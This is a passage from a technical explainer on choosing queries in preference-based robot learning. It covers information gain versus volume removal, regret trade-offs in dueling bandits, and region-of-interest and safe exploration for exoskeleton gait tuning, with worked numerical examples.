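On the four gaits, volume removal reverses the ranking by information gain. Repeating A scores 0.50, B just under 0.50, C 0.39 and D 0.23. Even when it avoids identical options, volume removal tends towards pairs that people find hard to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed up to 10 metres per second considered equally likely. The robot splits the range in half by asking whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

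Earlier researchers nevertheless got good results with volume removal, because their programs usually didn't find the question it scores highest. The score has many local optima across the robot's possible movements, and an optimiser usually stops at one of them. The two movements in a question found this way are normally different, so the answer does teach the robot something. Bıyık (2022) writes in a later thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, that the method works "not despite the local optima, but thanks to them". A better optimiser could therefore have made the robot learn more slowly.

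### Tests with simulated users and people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car sharing a road with another vehicle, a machine that tosses a capsule into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past an obstacle. In each task the reward was a weighted sum of a few features, such as the car's speed and its distance from the middle of the lane, and the program had to learn the weights. The researchers drew 100 sets of true weights at random and simulated a person's answers from each. The program chose from 500,000 randomly generated questions. To measure progress, the researchers averaged the cosine of the angle between the true weights and each of 100 samples from the posterior. A score of 1 means the program has learned the weights perfectly.

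Information gain learned faster than volume removal on all four tasks, whether or not the simulated users could answer "about equal". When that answer was available, they gave it 46% of the time for two options of exactly equal reward. It helped volume removal because it stops identical options from being the best possible question. Information gain also learned faster on three of the tasks when the program searched all possible movements instead of the fixed list. The researchers left the Fetch arm out of this test because the search would have taken too long.

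The simulated users made fewer mistakes with information gain, especially on the early questions, though only slightly fewer than with questions picked at random. Information gain's questions were much easier to answer than those chosen by volume removal, which seeks out close calls.

In the trials with people, 15 participants answered questions about the simulated car and the tossing machine, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot. They first ranked the features by importance, to encourage them to answer consistently. Each then compared 30 pairs of movements, 15 chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen them. After each comparison, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the choice had been easy, and said whether they could tell the two movements apart.

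Participants rated the questions from information gain as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, though the difference was significant only for the car (p < 0.05) and the tossing machine (p < 0.005), not for the Fetch robot. At the end, the researchers showed each participant two movements, one optimised for the weights learned by each rule. Participants preferred the one from information gain for both the car and the tossing machine (p < 0.05). Computing the best movement for the Fetch arm was too slow, so that robot had no final test.

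The final preference is the most important of these results because it concerns what the robot learned, not only how the questions felt. It comes from 15 people and two simulated tasks, and information gain was compared only with volume removal. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, also mentions a side effect found by others. People treat a robot's questions as a sign of what it knows, so an easy question can make them think the robot hasn't understood something it has already learned.

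### Looking one question ahead

The rule so far is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best next question without considering the ones that will follow. It can miss a better sequence, since a less informative question now may lead to a much more informative one later. An ideal program would plan for every possible answer and every later question, but that problem is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect any efficient method to solve it in general.

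In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed a guarantee that choosing questions one at a time loses only a limited amount of information. They relied on submodularity, which Golovin and Krause (2011) describe as diminishing returns: adding an item to a small set helps more than adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Information gain has this property if the answers are independent of one another once the reward function is known, as *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) shows for observations in general. The usual answer model meets this condition because each answer has its own random error. A 1978 theorem then guarantees that if a program builds a list by always adding the most informative question, the list provides at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best list of the same length. A list three times as long, built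 the same way, provides at least 95% of the information in that best list.

The theorem applies to a list of questions chosen before any answers come in. A robot that picks each question based on the previous answers needs a stronger property, adaptive submodularity. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) defines this property as the requirement that the expected gain from any given question never rises as answers come in, whatever those answers are. Ordinary submodularity requires this only on average over the answers.

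An invented example with three types of wearer, who always answer consistently, shows the difference. Type 1 makes up 90% of wearers, and types 2 and 3 make up 5% each. Question X separates type 1 from the other two, and question Y separates type 3 from the other two. At the start, Y is worth only 0.29 bits, because its answer is almost certain. If the program asks X first, there is a 90% chance that the wearer is type 1, which leaves Y worth nothing. There is a 10% chance that the wearer is type 2 or 3, each equally likely, which makes Y worth a full bit. Asking X therefore lowers the average value of Y from 0.29 to 0.10 bits, so returns diminish on average, but Y's value more than triples if the wearer turns out not to be type 1.

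The 2020 paper by Bıyık and colleagues therefore drops the guarantee and states that information gain is submodular but not adaptively submodular. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) and Bıyık's thesis say the same. Greedy volume removal keeps a guarantee, but it covers only the volume removed, and a robot can remove a lot of volume by showing the same movement twice.

Greedy questions may still be good without the guarantee. If answers contain no noise, Golovin and colleagues report that greedy information gain needs at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. For the three types of wearer, that factor is 4. With noisy answers, *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that the greedy rule is close to optimal if the hypotheses remain sufficiently distinguishable despite the noise,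 and gives examples where it fails when they do not. For a robot learning from real people, the evidence for the greedy rule comes mostly from experiments.

### When to stop

Lindley suggested that researchers should keep experimenting until they have gained an amount of information fixed in advance. Bıyık and colleagues propose weighing information against the trouble of answering. They give each question Q a cost c(Q), which may reflect the time it takes or how hard it is to interpret, and choose the question with the highest value of

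information gain − c(Q)

The program stops when even the best question has a negative value. In the four-gait example, it prompts the wearer to try D if each trial subtracts 0.15 bits from a question's value, but stops if each trial subtracts 0.25 bits.

The researchers tested this with a cost that favoured options differing mainly in one feature. They tuned the cost on 100 simulated users and then ran the program on 100 others. In all four tasks, it stopped when the total information gained minus the total cost was close to its maximum. This is difficult to apply in practice because somebody has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth.

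Bıyık and colleagues also offer a proof that the stopping rule is optimal. They argue that if the best question now provides less information than it costs, diminishing returns ensure that no later question will provide more, so any longer series of questions must also cost more than it gains. The 2020 paper keeps this proof, although the step about later questions is safe only if the list of questions is fixed in advance. The three types of wearer provide a counterexample. Suppose each question costs 0.5 bits. X provides 0.47 bits and Y 0.29, so the rule stops at once. But the program could ask X, and then ask Y only after the surprising answer, which would gain 0.57 bits on average at an average cost of 0.55. The difference is tiny in this case, and the rule remains a sensible guide, but it can stop too early when one unlikely answer would make the next question much more informative.

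## Why can one way of choosing queries not serve both aims fully?

In the four-gait example, Thompson sampling usually picks A or B next, while information gain picks D. In ordinary bandits, where the program tries one action at a time and sees a numerical reward for it, a theorem shows that no method can achieve both the lowest cumulative regret and the best final recommendation. But the theorem is about long runs, and learning from comparisons raises other difficulties.

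### Three targets

A program can aim for low cumulative regret while it learns, a good recommendation at the end (low simple regret), or an accurate estimate of every action's reward. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the first two. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient needs a good treatment, so cumulative regret matters. A company that tests several face cream formulas before selling one cares about simple regret, because a poor formula does little harm during testing.

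People easily confuse a good recommendation with an accurate reward function, since both require exploration. Suppose two programs finish a fitting with these estimates:

| Gait | True reward | Program 1's estimate | Program 2's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| C | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| D | −3.0 | −0.5 | −3.1 |

Program 1's estimates are off by 1.0 on average, mostly because of C and D. It still recommends B, the best gait, so its simple regret is zero. Program 2's estimates are off by only 0.15 on average, but it ranks A above B and has a simple regret of 0.4. A perfect reward function would guarantee the right recommendation, but ranking the best action first is enough.

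Sequential Halving, a common method for finding a good action, takes advantage of this. It divides the trials into equal stages, tests the remaining actions equally often in each stage, and then discards the worse half. With 16 actions and 320 trials, it tests eight actions only five times each and the two finalists 75 times each. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2023) proves that Sequential Halving's worst-case simple regret is close to the lowest possible, although the method never measures the poor actions accurately.

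### A lower bound for ordinary bandits

Low cumulative regret does help with the recommendation. If a program recommends an action drawn at random from its own n trials, its expected simple regret equals its expected cumulative regret divided by n. But Bubeck and colleagues prove that low cumulative regret also limits how good the recommendation can be. Suppose a program's expected cumulative regret is at most a constant times G(n) on every problem where each trial either succeeds or fails. Then

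expected simple regret after n trials ≥ (Δ/2) · exp( −D · G(n) )

Here Δ is the difference in success rate between the best action and the second best, and D is a constant that depends on the problem but not on n. The bound holds whatever rule the program uses to turn its results into a recommendation. It requires at least three actions with different success rates, none of them 100%. It is guaranteed for at least one order of the actions, but not for every order, because a program that always tries and recommends action 3 has no regret if action 3 is the best.

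The proof considers a run of bad luck. Suppose the best action succeeds 60% of the time and the worst 20%. The best action fails all of its first ten trials with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, and the worst does so with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If both happen, the program has recorded only failures from the two actions, and its records would be the same if the actions were swapped. So, averaged over the two orders, it recommends the best action at most half the time.

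More trials of both actions would reveal the mistake. But if an action really always failed, every further trial of it would add regret, so a program with low regret must soon stop trying it. The number of times it can try such an action is at most proportional to G(n). The chance of that many failures in a row falls exponentially with their number, which gives the exponential in the bound.

The slowest growth in cumulative regret that a program can guarantee is logarithmic. With G(n) = ln n, the bound becomes a constant times n^(−D), so simple regret can fall no faster than a power of n. One program that achieves logarithmic growth is UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which always tries the action with the highest plausible reward.

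Uniform exploration, which tests all K actions equally often and recommends the one with the best average, does much better in the long run. Its expected simple regret is at most

Σ Δᵢ · exp( −Δᵢ² · n/K )

where Δᵢ is the shortfall of action i and n is a multiple of K. However, its cumulative regret grows in proportion to n.

Other methods fall in between. In one construction from the same paper, the program makes one exploratory trial and then uses its current recommendation once, makes another and uses the recommendation twice, and so on. By trial 1,000 it has made 44 exploratory trials. If the exploratory trials cycle through the actions, the bound for uniform exploration gives the middle row of this table. In the table, c is a positive constant that differs from row to row.

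| Method | Growth of cumulative regret | Fall in simple regret |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | log n | n^(−c) |
| Exploratory trials at growing intervals | √n | exp(−c√n) |
| Uniform exploration | n | exp(−cn) |

If simple regret falls as 1/n², doubling the number of trials divides it by four. If it falls exponentially, doubling the number of trials roughly squares it, so a regret of 0.001 falls to about 0.000001.

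Low regret also makes it hard to learn an accurate reward function. In n trials, UCB tries each poor action only about log n times, and the error in an action's average reward shrinks with the square root of the number of times it is tried. Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 doubles log n, so the error for a poor action falls by only about 30%, compared with 90% under uniform exploration.

The theorem applies to every method, so Thompson sampling has the same limit whenever its regret is logarithmic. Top-two Thompson sampling avoids the limit because it keeps testing other actions.

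### Short trials

Even if only the final recommendation matters, a fitting should not necessarily test all gaits equally. For moderate numbers of trials, a method designed for low cumulative regret can give better recommendations, because it soon concentrates on the promising actions, while uniform exploration spends just as many trials on hopeless ones. Bubeck and colleagues therefore advise reading their bound as a statement about very long runs, although it holds for any number of trials.

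The simulations covered two problems, each with 20 actions and run 10,000 times. Results were unclear for small numbers of trials, and in one problem uniform exploration did fairly well up to about 80 trials. At moderate numbers, UCB did better than uniform exploration in both problems. The simulations ended before uniform exploration could overtake UCB, and by the time it would, simple regret is often too small for a computer to represent accurately.

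The formula for uniform exploration gives a rough idea of how many trials count as "long". With 15 actions and a shortfall of 0.1, the exponent Δᵢ² · n/K reaches 1 only after 1,500 trials. In 20 trials, a wearer could try each of 15 step lengths once and five of them a second time. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer uniform exploration in an exoskeleton fitting. It also does not show that Thompson sampling gives the best recommendation after 20 trials, because what counts as a "small" or "moderate" number of trials depends on the unknown gaps between the actions.

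The theorem also treats the actions as unrelated. In the proof, unlucky results make the best action look worse than it is, and the mistake persists because the program can learn about that action only by trying it. A Gaussian process also learns about a gait from similar gaits, so trying those could correct the mistake.

With 10,000 gaits and 20 trials, the program cannot try every gait even once. Zhao and colleagues study this situation using a version of Sequential Halving that runs on random subsets of the actions. If enough actions are nearly as good as the best, the number of trials needed to find one within e of the best is roughly proportional to 1/e², however many actions there are. A wearer may be happy with any of several hundred good gaits, so finding one of these is often a more realistic goal than finding the best.

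### Paying for two actions and learning from their difference

In an ordinary bandit, a trial that adds regret also gives information about the action responsible. Comparisons break this link. If a person tries a and b, the average regret is

r_best − ( r(a) + r(b) ) / 2

which depends on the sum of the two rewards, while the probability of each answer depends only on their difference. Lowering both rewards by 1 raises the regret by 1 and leaves the answer as informative as before.

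To keep regret low, a program must eventually compare the best action with itself almost every time, although the answers provide no information. First it has to rule out the other actions. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, calculate how many comparisons this takes. If action i beats action j with probability p, where p is below one half, then ruling out i by comparing it with j takes about

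ln T / d(p), where d(p) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

comparisons in a long run of T rounds. They give an example in which action 1 beats each of three others 60% of the time, while the others form a cycle and beat each other 90% of the time. For T = 1,000, the formula gives 343 comparisons to rule out action 2 using action 1, but only 19 using the action that usually beats it. Measured in winning margins, the regret is about 17 in the first case and 2 in the second. The program does better by comparing two losing actions, even though neither is the best.

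This example depends on the cycle. If each action has a reward and the usual answer model holds, the best action is every other action's strongest opponent. Comparing a challenger with the best action is then the most informative way to rule out the challenger, and also the one with the least regret. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) likewise finds that comparisons between losing actions help most when the winner only narrowly beats an action that loses clearly to another. When actions have rewards, the conflict between low regret and a good recommendation is therefore mainly about how long to keep testing challengers.

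Some algorithms deliberately avoid early repeats. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, choose the pair with the highest value of

estimated r(a) + estimated r(b) + uncertainty about r(a) − r(b)

The last term is zero when a and b are the same. In the four-gait example, if the uncertainty term is one standard deviation of the difference, comparing A with B scores 2.5, A with itself 2.0, and A with D 1.0. If it is four standard deviations, roughly the width of the 95% range, comparing B with D scores highest. The size of this term therefore determines how much regret the program incurs to gain information.

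Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that the regret of this method grows about as √T, and conclude that learning from comparisons can be as efficient as learning from numerical rewards. Their bound also has a lower-order term with a factor that exceeds 22,000 if rewards range from −5 to 5, so the result is more reassuring for long runs than for a 20-trial fitting.

### Dueling Posterior Sampling

The mismatch between regret and information also affects proofs, as Dueling Posterior Sampling shows. Novoseller and colleagues designed this algorithm for a robot or other system that makes a sequence of moves, each of which may change its situation, or state. The program knows neither the effects of the moves nor the reward for making a given move in a given state. A path's total reward is the sum of the rewards along it. In each round, the algorithm goes through these steps:

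1. Draw a model of the moves' effects and a reward function from the posterior. Calculate the best policy for them, meaning the best move in each state at each step.
2. Make a second, independent draw and calculate its best policy.
3. Follow each policy once, and ask the person which path they prefer.
4. Update the model of the moves from both paths, and the reward estimates from the person's answer.

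To estimate rewards, the program counts how often each path made each move in each state. It then subtracts one path's counts from the other's and fits a linear regression to the differences. Suppose the person dislikes gravel, and both paths cross the same patch of it equally often. The gravel lowers both paths' reward but cancels out in the subtraction, so the person's answer gives no direct information about it.

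The standard proof for linear bandits fails when feedback comes from comparisons. It bounds the regret of each trial by the program's uncertainty about the chosen action's reward. Trying the action reduces that uncertainty, so total regret over T trials grows only about as fast as √T. But when a program compares two paths, it can repeatedly incur regret from a feature they share without becoming less uncertain about it. Novoseller and colleagues instead bound the information ratio, the squared regret divided by the information gained about the best policy.

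Their proof first shows that the sampled policies converge to the best one. It then bounds the regret of one policy while the other comes from a fixed distribution, and finally lets that distribution change and settle. With S states, A possible moves and T time steps, the expected regret grows at a rate of at most

S · √( 2 · A · T · log A )

Quadrupling the number of steps doubles this figure, so the average regret per step halves. The result holds with a chosen probability 1 − δ and only in the long run. It also relies on a linear link rather than a logistic or normal one.

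In simulations with 100 runs per setting, the algorithm did well on three kinds of task and came close to a similar method that was given the true numerical rewards. Versions that used Gaussian processes often did best, although the proof doesn't cover them. On one task, where a small reward is easy to find and a larger one is hard to reach, most versions did better with slightly noisier answers, because nearly perfect answers made it harder for the algorithm to move away from the small reward.

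### Does the same conflict hold for dueling bandits?

No one seems to have published a version of Bubeck and colleagues' theorem for comparisons. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) reviews earlier work on regret and best-action identification together, and cites the conflict between them as a result about ordinary bandits. Wang and Ding's own results suggest that, for comparisons, whether the two aims conflict depends on how one counts regret.

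One method aims to limit strong regret, which increases by 1 in every round that doesn't compare the best action with itself. The method first identifies a likely winner and then compares that action only with itself. To keep strong regret roughly proportional to log H over H rounds, it allows a probability of up to 1/(H + 1) of settling on the wrong action. This limit falls only polynomially with the number of rounds. Saad and colleagues instead use all their comparisons to identify the winner, and their probability of error falls exponentially.

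The earlier proof idea also seems to carry over to strong regret. A program with low strong regret must soon stop testing actions that appear inferior. If the best action loses its early comparisons by bad luck, the program may discard it and from then on compare the wrong winner with itself. Those comparisons can never reveal the mistake.

Weak regret is zero whenever at least one of the two actions is the best, so the program can keep testing challengers against its current favourite. Once the favourite is the best action, this testing adds no weak regret, however long it continues. In *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret*, Chen and Frazier (2017) prove bounds on weak regret that do not grow with the number of rounds, whereas worst-case strong regret must grow at least in proportion to N log T for N actions and T rounds.

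Building on this approach, Wang and Ding give a single method that identifies the best action with probability at least 1 − δ and also keeps total weak regret finite. Both the expected number of comparisons before it gives its answer and the expected weak regret are at most a constant times

(N / Δ²) · ( log(1/δ) + log(1/Δ) + 1 )

where Δ is now the smallest margin between any two actions, measured as a winning probability minus one half. For 15 gaits and a smallest margin of 0.1, N/Δ² alone is 1,500, far more than the number of comparisons in a fitting.

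Weak regret is a suitable measure when a person sees two film recommendations and watches the better one. But an exoskeleton wearer has to walk with both gaits to compare them, so a bad gait is unpleasant even when the other is the best available.

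## Why confine information gain to a region of interest?

In the four-gait example, the most informative next trial is gait D, which the wearer will probably hate. A session can include many such trials. ROIAL ("region of interest active learning"), which Li and colleagues designed for exoskeletons, still picks the most informative gait, but only from those the wearer can probably tolerate.

The first reason is comfort and safety, since a program that explores every kind of gait may repeatedly expose the exoskeleton's wearer to bad ones. Trials are also scarce, and each one used on an intolerable gait leaves one fewer for the others. Finally, accurate reward estimates are needed only for tolerable gaits. Someone designing the next exoskeleton needs to know that a gait is intolerable, but has little need to know whether its reward is −3 or −5.

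### The two regions

Li and colleagues use ordinal labels to divide the gaits into two regions. The region of avoidance contains the gaits in the lowest category, "very bad". They told wearers that this label meant a gait so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer would never want to repeat it. The region of interest contains all the other gaits, including those the wearer merely dislikes. For another task, researchers could put the two lowest categories in the region of avoidance.

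The aim is to make this error as small as possible:

error = Σ | r(a) − r̂(a) |, summed over the actions a in the region of interest

Here r̂(a) is the program's estimate of the reward r(a). If we set the boundary at a reward of −1 for the two programs from the previous section, D lies in the region of avoidance, since its true reward is −3.0. Program 1's errors add up to 4.0 over all four gaits but only 1.5 over A, B and C, because its largest error is on D.

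That mistake still matters, because Program 1 estimates D's reward at −0.5 and so would classify D as tolerable. The error formula doesn't count this mistake, although anyone using the results would want to know which gaits to avoid. In their simulations, Li and colleagues therefore also checked how well ROIAL predicted which region each action belongs to.

### One trial of ROIAL

The wearer starts with a randomly chosen gait and labels it. Every later trial goes as follows:

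1. The program draws a random subset of the available gaits and computes the posterior mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a) of each one's reward, using all the feedback so far.
2. It keeps a gait only if μ(a) + λ · σ(a) > b, where b is the boundary between the two regions and λ is a number that the researchers choose.
3. From the remaining gaits, it picks the one with the highest information gain, counting both the label and the comparison with the previous gait.
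4. The wearer walks, labels the gait, and compares it with the previous one if they have a preference.

The second step needs the labels because comparisons alone cannot show whether a gait is tolerable. A "very bad" label lowers the estimated reward of that gait and similar gaits, making the estimates more likely to fall below b. b stays fixed; the program could estimate it during the session, but that can take a lot of computation.

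Like LineCoSpar's lines, the random subset saves computation, but it covers the whole range of gaits instead of centring on the current favourite. In simulations with three settings, subsets of only five actions gave nearly the same accuracy as using every action.

### How λ changes the choice

The table applies the second step to the four gaits with b = −1. The middle columns give μ(a) + λ · σ(a). The last column gives the information gain from comparing each gait with A, leaving out the label for simplicity.

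| Gait | λ = −1 | λ = 0.45 | λ = 1 | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.06 |
| C | −1.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| D | −4.00 | −1.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| **Next gait** | **B** | **C** | **D** | |

The program picks C for any λ between −0.8 and 0.5. At λ = 0.45, for example, D falls just below the boundary. At λ = 1, D is eligible, and the program picks it instead. At λ = −1, the rule excludes C as well as D, so the program picks B, the most informative choice left.

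A positive λ gives uncertain gaits the benefit of the doubt, and a negative λ counts uncertainty against them. Since each reward has a normal distribution, the rule is the same as requiring

P( r(a) > b ) > Φ(−λ)

The left-hand side is the probability that the wearer can tolerate the gait. It is practically 100% for A and B, 79% for C and 31% for D. The right-hand side is the minimum probability required, which is 84% at λ = −1, 67% at λ = −0.45, 33% at λ = 0.45 and 16% at λ = 1. So a program with λ = 0.45 can pick a gait that the wearer will more likely than not find intolerable.

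A positive λ can even bring back a gait that the wearer has rejected. Suppose the wearer tries C, prefers A, and labels C "very bad". With the noise settings from earlier (c = 1 for comparisons and c′ = 0.5 for labels), the Laplace approximation gives C a mean of −1.15 and a standard deviation of 0.69. At λ = 0.45, the mean plus λ standard deviations is −0.84, so C remains eligible. Because the model treats the label as noisy, C still has a 41% chance of being tolerable under this approximation. At λ = 0 or below, this one trial would exclude C.

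### Does avoiding bad actions cost accuracy?

Li and colleagues tested λ on 50 artificial reward functions with three settings each, drawing 500 actions at random for every trial. They counted how many of the chosen actions lay in the region of avoidance and measured how well the program predicted labels and preferences inside the region of interest.

The program tried fewer intolerable actions when λ was lower, because with a high λ it needed more trials before its estimate of a bad action, plus the allowance for uncertainty, fell below the boundary. At λ = −0.45, it predicted preferences about as well as an unrestricted program and predicted labels slightly better. One likely explanation is that the unrestricted program used some of its trials on actions outside the region, and those answers helped little with predictions inside it.

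These results support a conservative setting, but the trials with three exoskeleton users used λ = +0.45, which lowers the required probability from 67% to 33%. The simulations suggest that this would lead to more visits to the region of avoidance. The simulated users' answers came from the same kind of model that the program assumes, but a real wearer's labels may be less consistent.

For the POLAR toolbox, Tucker and colleagues compared region-restricted information gain with Thompson sampling on an artificial reward function. Thompson sampling concentrated on actions with high rewards, while information gain spread its trials more evenly but avoided the lowest-reward actions.

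### Safe exploration

ROIAL may try a gait unless it has enough evidence against it. Methods for safe exploration instead try an action only when they have strong evidence that it is safe. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) presents one such method, StageOpt. The researchers, who also developed Self-Sparring, wanted to tune electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad setting can be painful or set back a patient's recovery.

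StageOpt estimates safety separately from benefit. In its simpler version, an action counts as safe if

μ(a) − β · σ(a) ≥ h

where μ and σ now describe the action's safety, h is the safety threshold, and β is a positive margin. This is almost the same as ROIAL's rule with λ = −β, but β comes from a formula that supports a guarantee:

β = B + s · √( 2 · (γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

Here s is the noise in the measurements, B limits how large and uneven the true safety function can be, γ is the most information the trials so far could have provided, and δ is the accepted probability of ever trying an unsafe action. With B = 1, s = 0.5, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, β is about 3.1. If we use the four gaits' rewards as their safety values and set the threshold at −1, gaits A and B pass and gait C fails by a wide margin.

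The margin has to be this large because the guarantee covers the whole session. If β were 2, an action that only just passed would have a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. If the program tried 20 such actions, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe trial would be 37%.

The program cannot start by itself, because before any feedback every action has the same mean and a large standard deviation, so none passes. Someone therefore has to supply at least one action that they already know to be safe. The version of StageOpt with a proof also assumes that safety changes by no more than a known amount over a given distance. Suppose a 12-centimetre step has a safety value of at least 0.5, the threshold is −1, and safety can change by at most 0.5 per centimetre. All steps between 9 and 15 centimetres are then safe. In its first stage, StageOpt repeatedly tries the most uncertain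 action that could enlarge the safe region, until the region stops growing. In the second stage, it looks for the most beneficial action inside that region.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action tried in the first stage is safe, but their method may miss the best action. If a wearer would prefer 18-centimetre steps but finds everything between 14 and 16 centimetres unsafe, a program that starts at 10 centimetres may never reach them. ROIAL could reach them because it draws gaits from the whole range.

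The researchers used StageOpt in 564 trials over ten weeks with one patient, who had paralysis in all four limbs and was practising gripping. StageOpt chose electrode patterns and learned from comparisons how much they helped. It tried no unsafe patterns, and after about 400 trials it found patterns that worked better than the physician's best choice. This is encouraging evidence that safe exploration can work with a real patient, but it took hundreds of trials, and an exoskeleton fitting may have only 20 or 40.

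Safe exploration is the sensible choice when one bad trial could injure someone, because no information about their preferences would make up for the injury. But if a bad trial only means a minute of unpleasant walking, the same caution would rule out many gaits that the wearer might like. Li and colleagues consider occasional bad trials acceptable for their exoskeleton, whose gaits engineers had already computed to be dynamically stable. ROIAL itself does not guarantee safety. Its first gait is random, and it locates the boundary of the region of interest partly by trying gaits outside it.

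### A separate safety system

The learning program can also be less cautious if something else prevents accidents. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, using a four-legged robot that walks between obstacles. A controller corrects the robot's movements if they would bring it too close to an obstacle. The researchers had to choose from more than 13,000 combinations of four settings that determine how cautious the controller is.

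When researchers based two of the controller's settings on worst-case estimates of the robot's measurement errors, the robot stayed safe but failed to get past the obstacles. They then used SA-LineCoSpar, which adds ROIAL's eligibility rule to LineCoSpar. In each round, the program removes actions that fail the rule, then uses Thompson sampling to choose from the rest. A person watches the robot, compares its behaviour under different settings, and labels each one "safe" or "unsafe". Here "unsafe" means undesirable, not catastrophic, because the controller gives the robot some protection with any positive settings.

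The researchers ran 30 rounds in simulation, seven in the laboratory and three outdoors on grass, with three combinations of settings per round. They used λ = −0.5, which requires a 69% probability of being safe. In simulation, the robot learned to get between the obstacles with only minor violations of the safety limit. A separate test on an artificial reward function, averaged over 50 runs, gave results similar to ROIAL's simulations. Lower values of λ led to fewer unsafe actions and only slightly slower learning.

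The eligibility rule matters less for Thompson sampling, which seldom selects gait D even without it. In the four-gait example, excluding D raises the expected reward of the next trial from about 0.70 to 0.85 with Thompson sampling, and from −2.0 to −0.2 with information gain.

### A trusted baseline instead of a threshold

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) avoids the need for labels by defining safety relative to a trusted action, called the baseline. The baseline might be the recommendation or written answer an existing system would give.

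An action's score is its probability of beating the best one available, so the best action scores one half. A pair's score is that of its better action. At every point in the session, the total score of the pairs so far must be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have scored.

This example uses the true rewards from the previous section (A 1.0, B 1.4, C −0.2, D −3.0), the logistic link with noise 1, A as the baseline, and α = 0.05. B scores 0.50, A 0.40, C 0.17 and D 0.01, so the pairs must average at least 0.38. Comparing A with B scores 0.12 above this target, and comparing C with D scores 0.21 below it. Two comparisons of A with B are therefore enough to offset one comparison of C with D.

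The program does not have these scores, so it uses cautious estimates. It identifies the actions that could still be the best and selects the two whose difference in reward is most uncertain. If it has enough credit, it shows that pair. Otherwise it pairs the baseline with whichever of those actions makes the comparison most informative. With high probability, the program meets the constraint throughout, and the extra regret from this caution doesn't grow with the length of the session.

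In simulations of 10,000 rounds with α = 0.05, an unconstrained version of the program fell as low as 84% of the baseline's total score and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. The constrained version never fell below 99%, but had 39% more regret than the unconstrained version. These results support the method's safety, but the proof does not cover them because the simulations used smaller allowances for uncertainty than it requires.

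Like weak regret, this score depends only on the better action in each pair, so it would not protect an exoskeleton wearer from the worse one. Comparing A with D scores 0.40, the same as comparing A with itself. Judging each gait separately, as ROIAL does, makes more sense for a wearer.

### Where to ask and what to learn

ROIAL's stated aim concerns only the region of interest, but its formula for information gain includes the reward function over all actions. The region therefore limits which gaits ROIAL may try, but not what the formula measures information about. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) separates these choices by defining one set of actions that the program may try and another, the target, whose values it needs to learn. The paper's main rule is to try the permitted action that provides the most information about the target.

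This rule would often make the same choice as ROIAL. Under the usual answer model, a comparison depends only on the rewards of the two gaits compared, and a label depends only on the reward of the gait being labelled. If those gaits lie in the region of interest, the feedback gives the program information about other gaits only through them, so the information about all rewards exactly equals the information about rewards in the region. Hübotter and colleagues note that their rule reduces to ordinary information gain whenever every permitted action belongs to the target.

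The two can differ after a bad trial. Suppose the wearer has just walked with D and will compare the next gait with it. Comparing A with D gives about 0.2 bits of information, but almost all of it is about D. The comparison gives only about 0.002 bits about A's reward, which the program has already estimated well. A rule that counts only information about the region of interest would exclude the information about D and might choose another gait. Something similar happens when λ is positive, because the program may then try gaits that probably lie in the region of avoidance and count all the information gained about them.

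A larger mismatch comes from measuring progress in bits. ROIAL's stated error adds up the mistakes over all tolerable gaits, whereas entropy counts gaits whose rewards rise and fall together as a single unknown. Imagine that a wearer gives numerical ratings with a noise variance of 0.25. The region contains one unusual gait, whose reward has a variance of 1.0, and ten nearly identical gaits, whose rewards have a variance of 0.8 and are almost perfectly correlated. For a numerical rating,

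information gain = ½ · log₂( 1 + variance of the reward / variance of the noise )

Trying the unusual gait provides 1.16 bits and trying any of the ten provides 1.04, so a program that maximises information gain tries the unusual one. That lowers the expected total error by about 0.4. Trying one of the ten would lower it by about 3.7, because the program would learn about all ten at once.

Hübotter and colleagues also study a rule that would make the better choice here. It picks the action that most reduces the sum of the variances over the target. In their tests, this rule reduced total variance faster than the information rule did, but reduced entropy more slowly. If researchers want a small total error over the tolerable gaits, the variance rule seems closer to that aim than ROIAL's rule.

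Their theory also shows what a restriction on trials costs. For numerical measurements with normal noise, and under some further conditions, the uncertainty about any target action a after n trials satisfies

variance of r(a) ≤ irreducible part + C · γ(n) / √n

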